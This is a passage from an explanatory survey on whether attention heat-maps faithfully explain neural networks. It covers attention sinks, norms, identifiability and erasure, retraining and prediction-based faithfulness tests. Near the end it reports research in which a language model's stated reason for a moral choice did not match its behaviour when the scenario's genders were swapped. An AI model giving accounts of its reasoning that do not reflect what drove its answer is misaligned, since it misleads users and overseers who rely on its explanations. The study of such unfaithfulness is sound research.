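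| film | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| superb | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| dull | 0.05 | −4.0 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

The contributions add up to 0.18, so the verdict is favourable. For the last column, we delete each word in turn and rescale the other two weights to sum to one. Deleting "superb", which has only 15% of the weight, flips the verdict, but deleting "film", which has 80%, doesn't.

Deleting "film" still changes the score by 0.32, about as much as deleting "superb". Very little of this change comes from the content of "film". If we set its value to zero and leave the weights unchanged, the score falls only to 0.10. The rest comes from the rescaling, which multiplies the other two weights by five.

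Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, looked for this mismatch between weight and content in BERT, a pretrained transformer from 2018 that learned to fill in masked words. They wrote the output of an attention head as

output = Σ α(i) f(x(i)),

where α(i) is the attention weight and f(x(i)) is the value vector after the head's final matrix multiplication. They then measured the length, or norm, of each term α(i) f(x(i)) instead of looking at α(i) alone. In the head where the vectors varied most, the longest was about 13 times as long as the shortest, so equal weights could belong to very unequal terms.

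BERT's input contains a separator token after each passage, and earlier work had found that many heads put large weights on it. Kobayashi and colleagues tested BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and found that these separators added little to the heads' outputs. The weight on a separator and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vector tended to be short where the weight was large. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. The weights are therefore most misleading for separators and, to a lesser degree, punctuation, which are often the darkest parts of a heat-map.

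BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words through shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but a word's rarity had almost no relation to its average weight (0.06).

They also tested the norms on a German-to-English translation model, matching each translated word to the source word with the largest weight or the largest norm. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for norms. This makes norms a more plausible explanation, but not necessarily a more faithful account of how the model produced the translation.

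A vector's norm also doesn't measure how the rest of the network uses the vector. In the earlier example where the next layer used only the second number of the read, item A had the largest weight and the longest vector, (3, 0), but contributed nothing. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel. So a short vector is good evidence that a read added little, but a read with a long vector may also have had little effect.

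### A position holds more than its word

The mixing that weakened the link between words and attention weights in BiLSTMs also occurs in transformers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured it in BERT, using gradients to calculate how sensitive the hidden state at each position was to each input token. It then divided each sensitivity by the total over all tokens to get each token's share.

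The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own token at 30% of positions. When a head in a late layer reads the position of "dreadful", most of what it reads may therefore come from other words.

A share of 10.7% is well above an equal split, which would give each token less than 2%, since the inputs averaged 58 tokens. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to identify which input token a hidden state belonged to, and it was right for 93% of tokens in the last layer. The label on a heat-map is therefore usually correct for its position. But a vector can consist mostly of context and still contain enough information to pick out "dreadful" from about 58 candidates, and the model may be using the context.

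Most of the mixing was local, and the nearest neighbours contributed the most at every depth. Colouring phrases instead of single words would therefore capture some of it. This works less well in the later layers, where distant tokens contributed more than in earlier ones.

In a BiLSTM classifier, the hidden state at an unimportant word may also hold very little information about that word. Tutek and Šnajder point out that training on sequence classification doesn't require the network to keep information about each word in that word's hidden state, and that LSTMs tend to lose information anyway. The model could therefore attend heavily to the hidden state at an unimportant word because of information it contains from elsewhere in the sequence.

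### Different weights can produce exactly the same read

Suppose the value vector of one item lies exactly halfway between those of two others. We can take 0.10 off the middle item's weight and add 0.05 to each of the other two without changing the head's output, so nothing later in the network changes either.

Brunner and colleagues show that this kind of freedom is unavoidable in long inputs. They call the weights identifiable if we can work them out uniquely from the head's output. With n positions and value vectors of d numbers, matching the output imposes d conditions on the n weights, and making them sum to one imposes another. That leaves at least

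n − d − 1

independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the output. Softmax weights are all above zero, so there is always room for a small move without making any of them negative. A head in BERT has d = 64, so an input of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 such directions.

This result is stronger than Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights, which only had to keep the final prediction nearly the same, because here the whole vector that the head passes on is exactly the same. But it applies only to the last step of the read. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the analysis skips the step where the model computes the weights from queries and keys, and finds that identifiability also depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. The head may be unable to produce some of the alternative weights, which is much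 the same objection that Wiegreffe and Pinter made to Jain and Wallace.

When attention weights are non-identifiable, two heat-maps may differ without any change in the output, though a trace still correctly records the weights the model used. To isolate the part of the weights that affects the output, Brunner and colleagues subtract the component that the value vectors cancel out, and call the rest effective attention. On Wikipedia passages, BERT's weights on the separator token peak in the middle layers, but this peak disappears in the effective attention. This agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found with a different method.

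Effective attention can include negative values, so its values can't be read as shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection for this reason. In BERT, effective attention generally equals ordinary attention for inputs shorter than 64 tokens, even when a heavily weighted vector has a very small norm. As Kobayashi and colleagues note, it accounts for whether a weight cancels out but not for how much a vector adds to the output.

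### The weight has to go somewhere

A head's attention weights must sum to one even when it has nothing useful to read, and in many transformers most of the unneeded weight goes to the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named such positions attention sinks.

"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" identified attention sinks while looking for a way to save memory. A language model normally keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory in long texts. When Llama-2-13B kept only those of the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity on a book rose to 5,158. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing between.) When it kept those of the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40.

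The first four words of a book can hardly matter much for predicting a word tens of thousands of tokens later. Xiao and colleagues tested this by replacing them with four line breaks, and the perplexity was 5.60. The model's predictions depended on having some tokens at the start of the text, but hardly on which tokens they were.

The film-review example shows why deleting a sink can be so damaging. If a sink holds 90% of a head's weight, deleting it multiplies all the other weights by ten. A head that was reading almost nothing then reads a strong blend of irrelevant tokens, and this happens in many heads at once.

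A sink at the first position also can't explain much about a prompt. In language models that write from left to right, each position can read only itself and earlier positions, so the first position reads only itself. If every prompt starts with the same beginning-of-sequence token, that position holds the same vectors every time. A weight of 0.9 on it shows that the head read little from the rest of the prompt, but not what the prompt contained.

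### What makes a token a sink

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token in Llama-3-8B has a far longer hidden state vector than other tokens, but unusually short keys and values. Other tokens attend to it heavily because their queries point in nearly the same direction as its key, which gives a high score even though the key is short. Reading it adds little to the output because its value is short.

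A head counted as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of its weight on average. In Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads met this criterion on ordinary text and 91% on sequences of random tokens, so the sink doesn't depend on meaning. The sink vanished when the input was a single repeated token, because every position then has the same hidden state as the first and the weight spreads over all of them.

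The clearest evidence that a sink needs no content comes from small models that Gu and colleagues trained. They gave each head an extra learnable key with its value fixed at zero, so attending to it added nothing to the head's output. In 73% of heads, the extra key received more than 0.3 of the weight, and the sink on the first token disappeared. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was 3.72, compared with 3.73 for the ordinary version.

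Gu and colleagues also tested whether the softmax causes the sinks. When they replaced it with a sigmoid, which scores each position separately and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, the share of heads with a sink in a one-billion-parameter model fell from 45% to 2%. The loss was slightly worse, at 3.10 instead of 3.07. Rescaling the sigmoid weights to sum to one brought the sinks back in a smaller model. So the requirement that weights sum to one accounts for much of the effect, though they say only that it does so "at least partially".

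Researchers have since looked for where sinks start. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that extreme values in the hidden state, called massive activations, appear within a single layer instead of building up gradually. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that in Llama-2, the norm of the first token's hidden state becomes much larger at the same layer where the sink appears, and considers this large norm a critical precursor.

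The timing fits, but a model doesn't need massive activations to send its unneeded attention weight somewhere, since Gu and colleagues' models with the extra key had none. The most I would conclude from these results is that an ordinary model, which has no spare key, may use massive activations to make its first token serve as one.

### Why a model might benefit from sinks

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful. Each read blends information from several positions, and after many layers the hidden states can become too similar to tell apart. A head that puts its weight on a sink adds almost nothing to the hidden states, so it leaves them distinct.

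One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B works almost like an if-else rule. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head concentrates its attention on it. Otherwise, it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. Of all the tokens plotted, the beginning-of-sequence token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. For most tokens, a heat-map of this head would be dark at the start of the text because the head is doing nothing.

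If sinks protect against too much blending, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more of them. In the Llama 3.1 models of 2024, Barbero and colleagues counted the heads that gave the first token at least 0.8 of their weight on average:

| Model | Attention heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% |

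They also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Sinks were nearly absent in models trained on 128-token texts and much more common in those trained on longer texts. Both results fit the theory, but the training experiment is better evidence because the three Llama models differ in more than their need to limit blending.

A more direct test is harder to interpret. Changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B had effects that spread much further through the hidden states if the beginning-of-sequence token had first been removed. The theory predicts this, but removing the token may also break the model in other ways, and a broken model might spread any change widely. In a small model from the same study, trained with the token always in first position, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which is a rise in perplexity from about 15 to 1,900.

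The two explanations are compatible. Because of the softmax, a head needs a sink in order to read nothing, and the theory about blending explains why reading nothing would be useful to so many heads. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink by the mismatch between attention and contribution, not by high attention alone.

Some models depend less heavily on their sinks than these do. Masked diffusion language models fill in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Rulli and colleagues found that these models' sinks move between passes and that masking the main ones causes only minor losses. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even in left-to-right models, the first token may be indispensable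 while many of the individual heads that attend to it are expendable.

The question "How important is the first token?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the intervention. Deleting a sink can make it look like the most important token in the prompt, while setting its value vector to zero in one head can make it look irrelevant. Leaving the sink out of the heat-map can also mislead. If a head gives 0.98 of its attention to the sink, 0.015 to one word and 0.005 to another, rescaling the weights without the sink gives 0.75 and 0.25. The head then appears to attend strongly to one word, when it hardly attended to either.

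### Information takes another route

A heavily read position may supply only a small part of the result, because the residual path adds the attention output to the old hidden state. Suppose the old hidden state contributes 5.0 to the predicted token's score and an attention head adds 0.3. The head's weights sum to one regardless of how much it contributes, so a heat map of them would look the same if the head had supplied the entire score.

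A heavy read can also repeat information that the receiving position already has. For example, an early head may copy information about a name to the final position, where the residual path preserves it. If a later head reads the same name, blocking that read may change little, even though the name could still have determined the answer through the earlier read.

In the extreme case described by Barbero and colleagues, a head puts all its weight on a sink with a very short value vector, so the read adds almost nothing and only the residual path carries information forward. Brunner and colleagues could still recover 93% of tokens from BERT's last layer, which suggests that the residual path preserves a good deal of information, though they didn't test it separately from attention.

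Later layers can also counteract what a read adds. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when a language model recalls facts, some late feed-forward layers lower the score of whichever token currently scores highest. An attention head may therefore strongly raise the right answer's score, and later layers may then reverse part of that increase.

### Other parts of the model compensate

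The same study found a reason to distrust small effects. When McGrath and colleagues disabled one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer than it had before. They called this the Hydra effect.

Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer. A later layer normally adds 0.2, but it adds 1.7 if the first layer hasn't already raised that score. With both layers working, the total is 2.2. Disabling the first layer lowers the total to 1.7, a drop of only 0.5, even though that layer had added 2.0.

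Here the deletion changes how the remaining parts behave, so the experiment alters the computation it was supposed to measure. This goes beyond the redundancy that Serrano and Smith worried about, where several sentences support the same topic and each contributes the same amount whether or not we delete the others.

McGrath and colleagues found such backups in a model trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to produce them. Because this model developed backups without being trained to cope with missing layers, it is harder to assume that other models don't have them.

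Researchers have also removed some heads from trained transformers with no loss of performance, and Kobayashi and colleagues cite studies where performance improved. These results show that a model can do without a head, but the head may still have contributed to the original output. A small effect after erasure is therefore weaker evidence than a large one. If deleting a read changes the answer, the read was needed for that answer under the conditions of the test. If nothing changes, the model may have ignored the read, or used it but had a substitute.

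McGrath and colleagues disabled whole layers, so their results don't measure how often a model compensates for a single missing position. Models seem likely to compensate in that case too, since many heads can read the same position and several positions can hold the same fact.

### A weight has no sign

Attention weights have no sign, so a heavily read item can be evidence against the output. This complicated Serrano and Smith's removal test, and it also makes heat-maps misleading. In the film-review example, "dull" lowers the score by 0.20. If its weight were larger, a heat-map would make it look more like a reason for the favourable verdict, even though it would be pushing the verdict the other way. The sign of an item's effect depends on the value vector and on what the later layers do with it.

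Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, show this happening in a model that answers questions about photographs. They removed the 10% of image regions with the largest attention weights and measured the model's confidence in its original answer. For many photographs the confidence rose, so the regions that a heat-map would present as the reason for the answer had been lowering the model's confidence in it.

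In many of these cases, the weights closely matched the effects in size. Such an explanation would score well on a test that ignores direction, even though anyone who relied on it would conclude the opposite of what is true. In the test that Liu and colleagues built to catch this error, explanations without a sign, such as raw attention, scored worst.

When there are more than two possible answers, a read can also affect the relative probabilities of the answers the model doesn't choose. A model choosing between "donut", "bagel" and "plate" may attend to a region because it rules out "bagel". Removing the region would make "bagel" more likely and "donut" less likely, and a single number per region can't represent these separate effects.

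### The same problems in an external memory

Most of these problems also affect networks with an external memory. A memory read is a weighted sum, so a heavily read cell may hold a vector that adds little to the output. Read weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether a cell's content counted for or against a prediction. This suggests another interpretation of La Rosa and colleagues' story about Tim, in which the sentence about his kites received most of the reads although the model predicted that he would ace the test. The model may have processed that sentence incorrectly, or the sentence may have counted against the predicted ending but been outweighed by other evidence.

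Brunner and colleagues' algebra also applies when a memory has many more cells than there are numbers in each cell. In one experiment, Graves and colleagues gave the Neural Turing Machine 128 cells of 20 numbers each. By the same algebra, if all the weights of a single read were above zero, they could vary in at least 107 directions without changing the result.

Reading by content also uses a softmax, so the controller has to read something at every step. La Rosa and colleagues' network has a gate that lets the controller skip a write, but no such gate for reads. The network may therefore not have needed some of the logged reads. Their experiments don't show whether unneeded reads concentrate on particular cells, as unneeded attention does on the first token in transformers.

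Like the residual path, the controller's hidden state can hold a second copy of a fact that is in the memory, so blanking a cell may have little effect even if the network was using it. The Hydra effect may not carry over to these networks, because they have no later attention layers to take over.

### What the weights capture in a simple model

Lopardo and colleagues, in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a transformer simple enough to describe with exact formulas. It has a single attention layer with several heads, followed by a linear layer that computes the score. No earlier layer mixes information between tokens, so each value vector comes directly from one token. They compared the model's attention weights with gradient and LIME explanations of the same model.

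For one head, the score is the sum of α(t) × s(t) over positions, as in Jain and Wallace's two-class models. Here s(t) is the amount the value vector at position t adds to the score per unit of attention weight. The attention weight α(t) measures how well the token's key matches the query, relative to the other tokens, and does not reflect the size or sign of s(t). With several heads, a token has a different α(t) and s(t) in each, and averaging the weights over the heads discards the information about which weight belonged to which value.

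Differentiating the score shows what a gradient adds. A small change to a token can change both its value and its match with the query, and the resulting change in the score is

α(t) × [change in s(t) + (s(t) − score) × change in the match].

As in Jain and Wallace's averaging model, the attention weight is a factor in the gradient, but the second term also depends on how far the token's worth is from the current score. In the film-review example, α(t) × (s(t) − score) is −0.06 for "film", 0.27 for "superb" and −0.21 for "dull". Slightly improving a token's match with the query would therefore change the score more than three times as much for "dull" as for "film", even though "film" has sixteen times the weight.

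Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME, despite their limitations, can capture more useful information than attention weights alone. The argument is convincing for this model because the formulas show exactly what the weights leave out. It supports gradients and LIME less strongly in a deep transformer, where mixing, residual paths and compensation between layers also make their results harder to interpret.

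## How can the faithfulness of a trace be tested?

There is no ground truth for what a neural network relied on. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, if we knew what was important to the model, we wouldn't need to estimate it. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, usually by changing something and checking whether the output responds as the explanation implies.

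### Erasing the highlighted words

Erasure is the most common test, and DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned it into two standard scores. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. (Jain and Wallace are both among its authors.) Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives its predicted class for the text x, and let r be the words that the explanation names. Then

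comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative. Removing the words named in the explanation lowers the probability to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. Keeping only those words lowers it to 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. Both results are good, because a faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

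Each score catches errors that the other misses. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "tedious", and either word is enough for the verdict, an explanation that names only "dreadful" scores well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness. An explanation that names only "not" in "not bad" can score well on comprehensiveness but poorly on sufficiency, because deleting "not" reverses the verdict but "not" alone doesn't reproduce it.

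The scores also depend on how many words the explanation names. An explanation that names the entire text has a perfect sufficiency score of zero, and removing it leaves no text to support the prediction. Comparisons therefore need explanations of equal length. Attention gives every word a score instead of picking a few, so Liu and colleagues took the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the results. In older designs, mostly LSTMs and convolutional networks with an attention layer, raw attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.248, compared with 0.060 for random scores, and a sufficiency of 0.105, compared with 0.226. In two transformers that answer questions about images, attention also did better than random scores, but the sufficiency gap was small (0.150 compared with 0.189). This fits the 2019 removal tests, in which attention identified important items better than chance.

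Good scores on both measures show that, at least for the kind of deletion used, the output depends on the named words and those words alone nearly reproduce it. They don't show how the model used the words. DeYoung and colleagues, who use these two scores, describe the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question.

### The model has never seen inputs like these

The main objection to erasure is that a text with words erased is unlike anything in the training data. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the model may have lost its evidence or be responding erratically to a strange input. The objection is especially strong against sufficiency tests, because they leave the model with only a few scattered words.

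Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way classified 63.53% correctly. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

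Liu and colleagues tried to limit the problem by averaging the results of three ways of removing a token: deleting it, setting the attention weights on it to zero, and replacing it with a mask symbol. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one method, but all three kinds of input may be unlike those the model was trained on.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues propose RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). They apply an explanation method to every image in the training and test sets, replace the highest-ranked pixels, train new networks from scratch on the modified images and measure their accuracy. If the method ranks the important pixels highest, accuracy should fall faster than it does when they replace random pixels. They repeat the test with different proportions of pixels replaced, training five networks each time.

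When Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that plain gradients or Integrated Gradients ranked highest, new networks trained on the altered images lost no more accuracy than when pixels were removed at random. Only methods that averaged the squares of many noisy estimates, or took their variance, clearly beat random removal.

ROAR tests a different model from the one that needed explaining. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. That is reasonable, but if accuracy doesn't fall, the original model may still have relied on those inputs. Suppose medical records contain two equally good signs of diabetes, a drug name and a test result, and the original model uses only the drug name. A faithful explanation highlights the drug name. If we remove the drug name from every record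 and retrain, the new model learns to use the test result and performs just as well, so the faithful explanation scores badly.

Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with an experiment on artificial data. Each example has 16 numbers, only four of which contain the signal that determines the label. The researchers built the worst ranking they could, with the other 12 numbers first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed numbers in this order, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 and began on the four with the signal. They conclude that retraining evaluates the ranking correctly.

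However, their equation for the data also adds the same random noise, in different amounts, to all 16 numbers, so the original model can use the 12 to help cancel it. In the simplest case, one number is signal + noise and another is the noise alone. The second is unrelated to the label, but subtracting it from the first recovers the signal, so a model that has learned to subtract will fail without it. A linear model fitted to Hooker and colleagues' data will generally do something similar. Accuracy therefore fell without retraining at least partly because the original model depended on the 12 numbers. The retrained model could cancel the noise using the remaining four, so ROAR correctly showed that the 12 aren't needed to predict the label but missed that the original model depended on them.

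Retraining has other problems. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If an explanation always removes the last sentence of negative reviews and the first sentence of positive ones, the gaps alone reveal the label. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR consistently gives better scores to blurry explanations of images. This may be because a blurry explanation removes whole patches, whereas a network can often infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours. Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues' experiments required well over a thousand training runs, which would be impractical for a large language model.

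### Holding the amount of information fixed

Zhao and Shan (2024) proposed a less abrupt way to erase words, which blanks them at random with probabilities that depend on their scores. To measure sufficiency, they keep each word with a probability equal to its score, so a word with a score of 0.8 is kept in 80% of the trials. To measure comprehensiveness, they blank each word with that probability instead. Higher values are better for both of these soft measures.

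Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this favours methods whose scores are generally high. They tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews. Random scores kept 80 words on average, whereas attention from the model's last layer kept 17. Random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.052 for attention, and beat every other established method in the comparison. The model could reproduce its output better simply because it had more of the review.

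Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, which they choose so that the average equals a fixed target. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which keeps their order but lowers the average from 0.60 to 0.42. Once all methods keep the same expected number of words, their results are comparable. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and summarise each method by the area under its curve.

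With this correction, last-layer attention beat random scores on sufficiency in both language models tested, by 0.493 to 0.427 in the first and 0.461 to 0.365 in the second. On comprehensiveness, it did no better than random scores in the first model (0.768 against 0.779) and barely better in the second (0.507 against 0.499).

The averages for the first model depend heavily on BoolQ, one of the five datasets, which consists of yes/no questions about passages. All the comprehensiveness scores on BoolQ were above 1, which means that blanking part of the text changed the output more than blanking all of it. Without BoolQ, attention averages 0.567 in the first model and random scores average 0.502, while in the second model attention averages slightly below random. So there is some evidence that last-layer attention finds words that are sufficient for the output, but little evidence that it finds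 most of the words the output depends on.

Most of the methods in Huang and Chan's study beat random scores only when the model kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. They also concede that, even when the number of words is controlled, a text with blanked embeddings may be unlike real text.

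### Using removals that the model was trained for

A third reply is to restrict the test to changes that the model has learned to handle. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define a faithful explanation by two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the explanation predicts the effect of a change to within some tolerance ξ:

|observed change in output − predicted change| ≤ ξ.

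The second requirement, validity, is that the model's training covered changes of this kind. Suppose an explanation predicts that masking "dreadful" will lower the score for "negative" by 2.0, and the score falls by 1.8. With a tolerance of 0.3, the explanation meets the agreement requirement, but it is valid only if the model's training data included masked words.

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, and the definition suits the model they built, which was trained on masked text. The definition is still useful because it separates two kinds of failure. For example, when Hooker and colleagues' network fell to 0.5%, the removal was invalid, so we can learn little about any explanation from the result.

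Agreement is a demanding condition for attention because a weight of 0.67 doesn't predict any particular change in the output. We need a rule for converting weights into predictions before we can check them.

Even a valid masking test can understate how much a model relied on a word. A model trained to fill in masked words may guess "dreadful" from the rest of the sentence, so masking the word changes little even if the model relied on it in the original text. Most language models are trained on unmasked text, so the test isn't valid for them under this definition. We could train such a model further on masked inputs, but this would change the model, though less drastically than ROAR does.

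### Cases where part of the answer is known

Some tests don't need an answer key because they create a situation where we know part of the answer. For example, La Rosa and colleagues borrowed randomisation checks from Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in which the explanation should change if the model has random parameters or was trained on shuffled labels.

These checks can expose methods that ignore the model. For example, Hooker and colleagues use an edge detector as a control. It outlines the objects in a photograph without access to the network, so its maps may look sensible but would be identical for a random network. Attention weights are much less likely to fail this way because the network computes them from its parameters, so randomising the parameters will almost always change them. Passing is therefore very weak evidence that an attention trace is faithful. Memory tracking passed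 the check with random parameters, but its ranking reversed after training on shuffled labels.

A more informative approach is to plant a shortcut, as Bastings and colleagues did for text classifiers in 2022. We could insert a made-up word such as "zibble" into some training reviews and label all of them positive. A model trained on this data will probably learn that "zibble" means "positive". If it does, a faithful explanation of its prediction for a review containing "zibble" should rank that word at or near the top. La Rosa and colleagues' maze was a test of this kind, since they knew which step of the corridor contained the useful symbol.

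The researcher has to confirm that the model uses the shortcut, for instance by adding "zibble" to negative reviews and checking whether the prediction flips. Knowing how the data were made isn't enough, as the noise in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data shows.

A failure is strong evidence against the explanation. If "zibble" controls the prediction but gets little attention, the heat-map has missed the main cause. This can happen in a BiLSTM because the hidden state at another position may carry the information that "zibble" was present. A pass is weaker evidence for the explanation, because a single strange word that determines the answer is unusually easy to find. The same explanation might do much worse on a review whose verdict depends on ten ordinary words and how they combine.

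### Checking the direction of the effect

Liu and colleagues' Faithfulness Violation Test checks whether an explanation gets the direction of an input's effect right. It removes the item with the largest score, ignoring the sign. If the score is positive, the model's confidence in its answer should fall, and if the score is negative, it should rise. Anything else counts as a violation. Attention weights are never negative, so a violation occurs whenever removing the most attended item makes the model more confident.

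Liu and colleagues ran the test on nine datasets covering six tasks. In the older designs, raw attention had a violation rate of 30.9%, compared with 42.5% for random scores. In the two transformers, the rates were 45.4% for raw attention and 46.8% for random scores. So when a heat map for one of those transformers marked an image region or word as the main reason for an answer, it was wrong about the direction of its effect almost as often as a random choice.

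They attribute much of this to the missing sign, but one of their experiments suggests a second cause. They multiplied each attention weight by the absolute value of its gradient, so the scores still couldn't be negative. On Yelp reviews, the violation rate fell from 31% to 15%. Since neither version has a sign, the improvement must come from choosing a better top item, which means raw attention also tends to put the wrong item first. Restoring the gradient's sign reduced the rate further, to 2%.

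The violation rate also rose for almost all explanation methods when Liu and colleagues added layers to networks for two sentiment datasets. This is a bad sign for large language models, which have many more layers, although the experiment doesn't show whether the trend continues that far.

Passing this test is only modest evidence of faithfulness, because random scores passed more than half the time and the test examines only one item per input. The test also uses erasure, so some apparent violations could be the model's response to an unnatural input, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

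### Blocking one read

The tests described so far change the input, but a trace indicates something more specific, that one position read another. Researchers can test this directly by blocking the read and leaving the text unchanged. In a transformer, they set the score for the chosen pair of positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. They can do this in one head, one layer or a range of layers. Geva and colleagues (2023) used this method to study how language models recall facts.

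Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". We could block the final position from reading "Eiffel Tower" in the upper half of the layers. If "Paris" becomes much less likely, the answer depended on those reads. If it doesn't, the information may have reached the final position in a lower layer, or moved to the word "is" first and travelled from there. Repeating the experiment with other positions and layers can narrow down the route. We can use an attention trace to choose which reads to block first, and blocking them tests whether the answer depended on them.

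Blocking a read leaves the input as an ordinary sentence, which avoids part of the objection to erasure, but it can put the network into a state that it never reaches by itself. The softmax also shifts the blocked weight to other positions, so the effect combines the loss of one read with the strengthening of others, as it did for "film" in the film-review example.

Huang and Chan separate the effect of removing words' content from the effect of the resulting change in attention. In what they call dynamic routing, the model recomputes its attention after words are erased. In fixed routing, it keeps the attention weights from the original run, so the output changes mainly because the words' content is missing. Fixed routing is closer to what a trace describes, since a trace records the weights of that run. Dynamic routing is more informative about what the model would do with a different text.

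As with erasure, a large change after blocking a read is stronger evidence than a small one, because the model may have a substitute for that read.

### Predicting what the model will do next

People often want an explanation so that they can anticipate a model's behaviour, and this suggests a test that needs no erasure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, show an observer a question and a model's answer to it. The observer must predict the model's answer to a similar question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. They measure the benefit as

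normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, it removes 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the gain is 20%.

Pairs of similar questions from real datasets can be used to test whether an explanation is faithful. In one dataset, a model decides from a patient's description whether the patient has heart disease. The second patient in a pair differs from the first in at most two features, and the second input is therefore as natural as the first. If the model changes its answer when only the patient's age changes, a faithful explanation of the first answer should have mentioned age.

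Mayne and colleagues studied explanations that 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote about their own answers. They tested whether the explanations helped observers predict the models' other answers. The observers were five language models, some of which were among the 18. The explanations improved prediction by 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer. This comparison matters because a sensible account of heart disease, for example, might help an observer guess a model's answers on the subject whether or not it describes that model.

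In about 5–15% of cases, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it swerved.

These results come from written explanations, so they don't transfer to attention. But the same design would work for a heat-map. Observers would see a patient record with and without the highlights, and the test would measure whether the highlights help them predict the model's next answer. This would be a hard test, because a heat-map can show that age received attention but not whether being older raises or lowers the risk. A failure would also be ambiguous, since the observer might have misread a faithful heat-map. Success wouldn't prove that the explanation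 matches the model's computation, because an explanation can help people predict a model's behaviour without describing how the model computes its answers.

### Why human approval is not a test

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, show how much people's approval of an explanation can differ from its faithfulness. Their model, an LSTM with attention, reads a sentence and decides how one person or thing in it regards or affects another. In "I respect my collaborator", the answer is positive, and a human annotator would mark "respect" as the reason. They trained one version in the usual way and another with a penalty whenever its attention differed from the words annotators had marked.

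Crowd workers compared heat-maps from the two versions for sentences in the MPQA dataset that both had classified correctly. They judged the trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time and the ordinary attention 87.9% of the time. They preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of comparisons and the ordinary attention in 18.0%, and the rest were ties.

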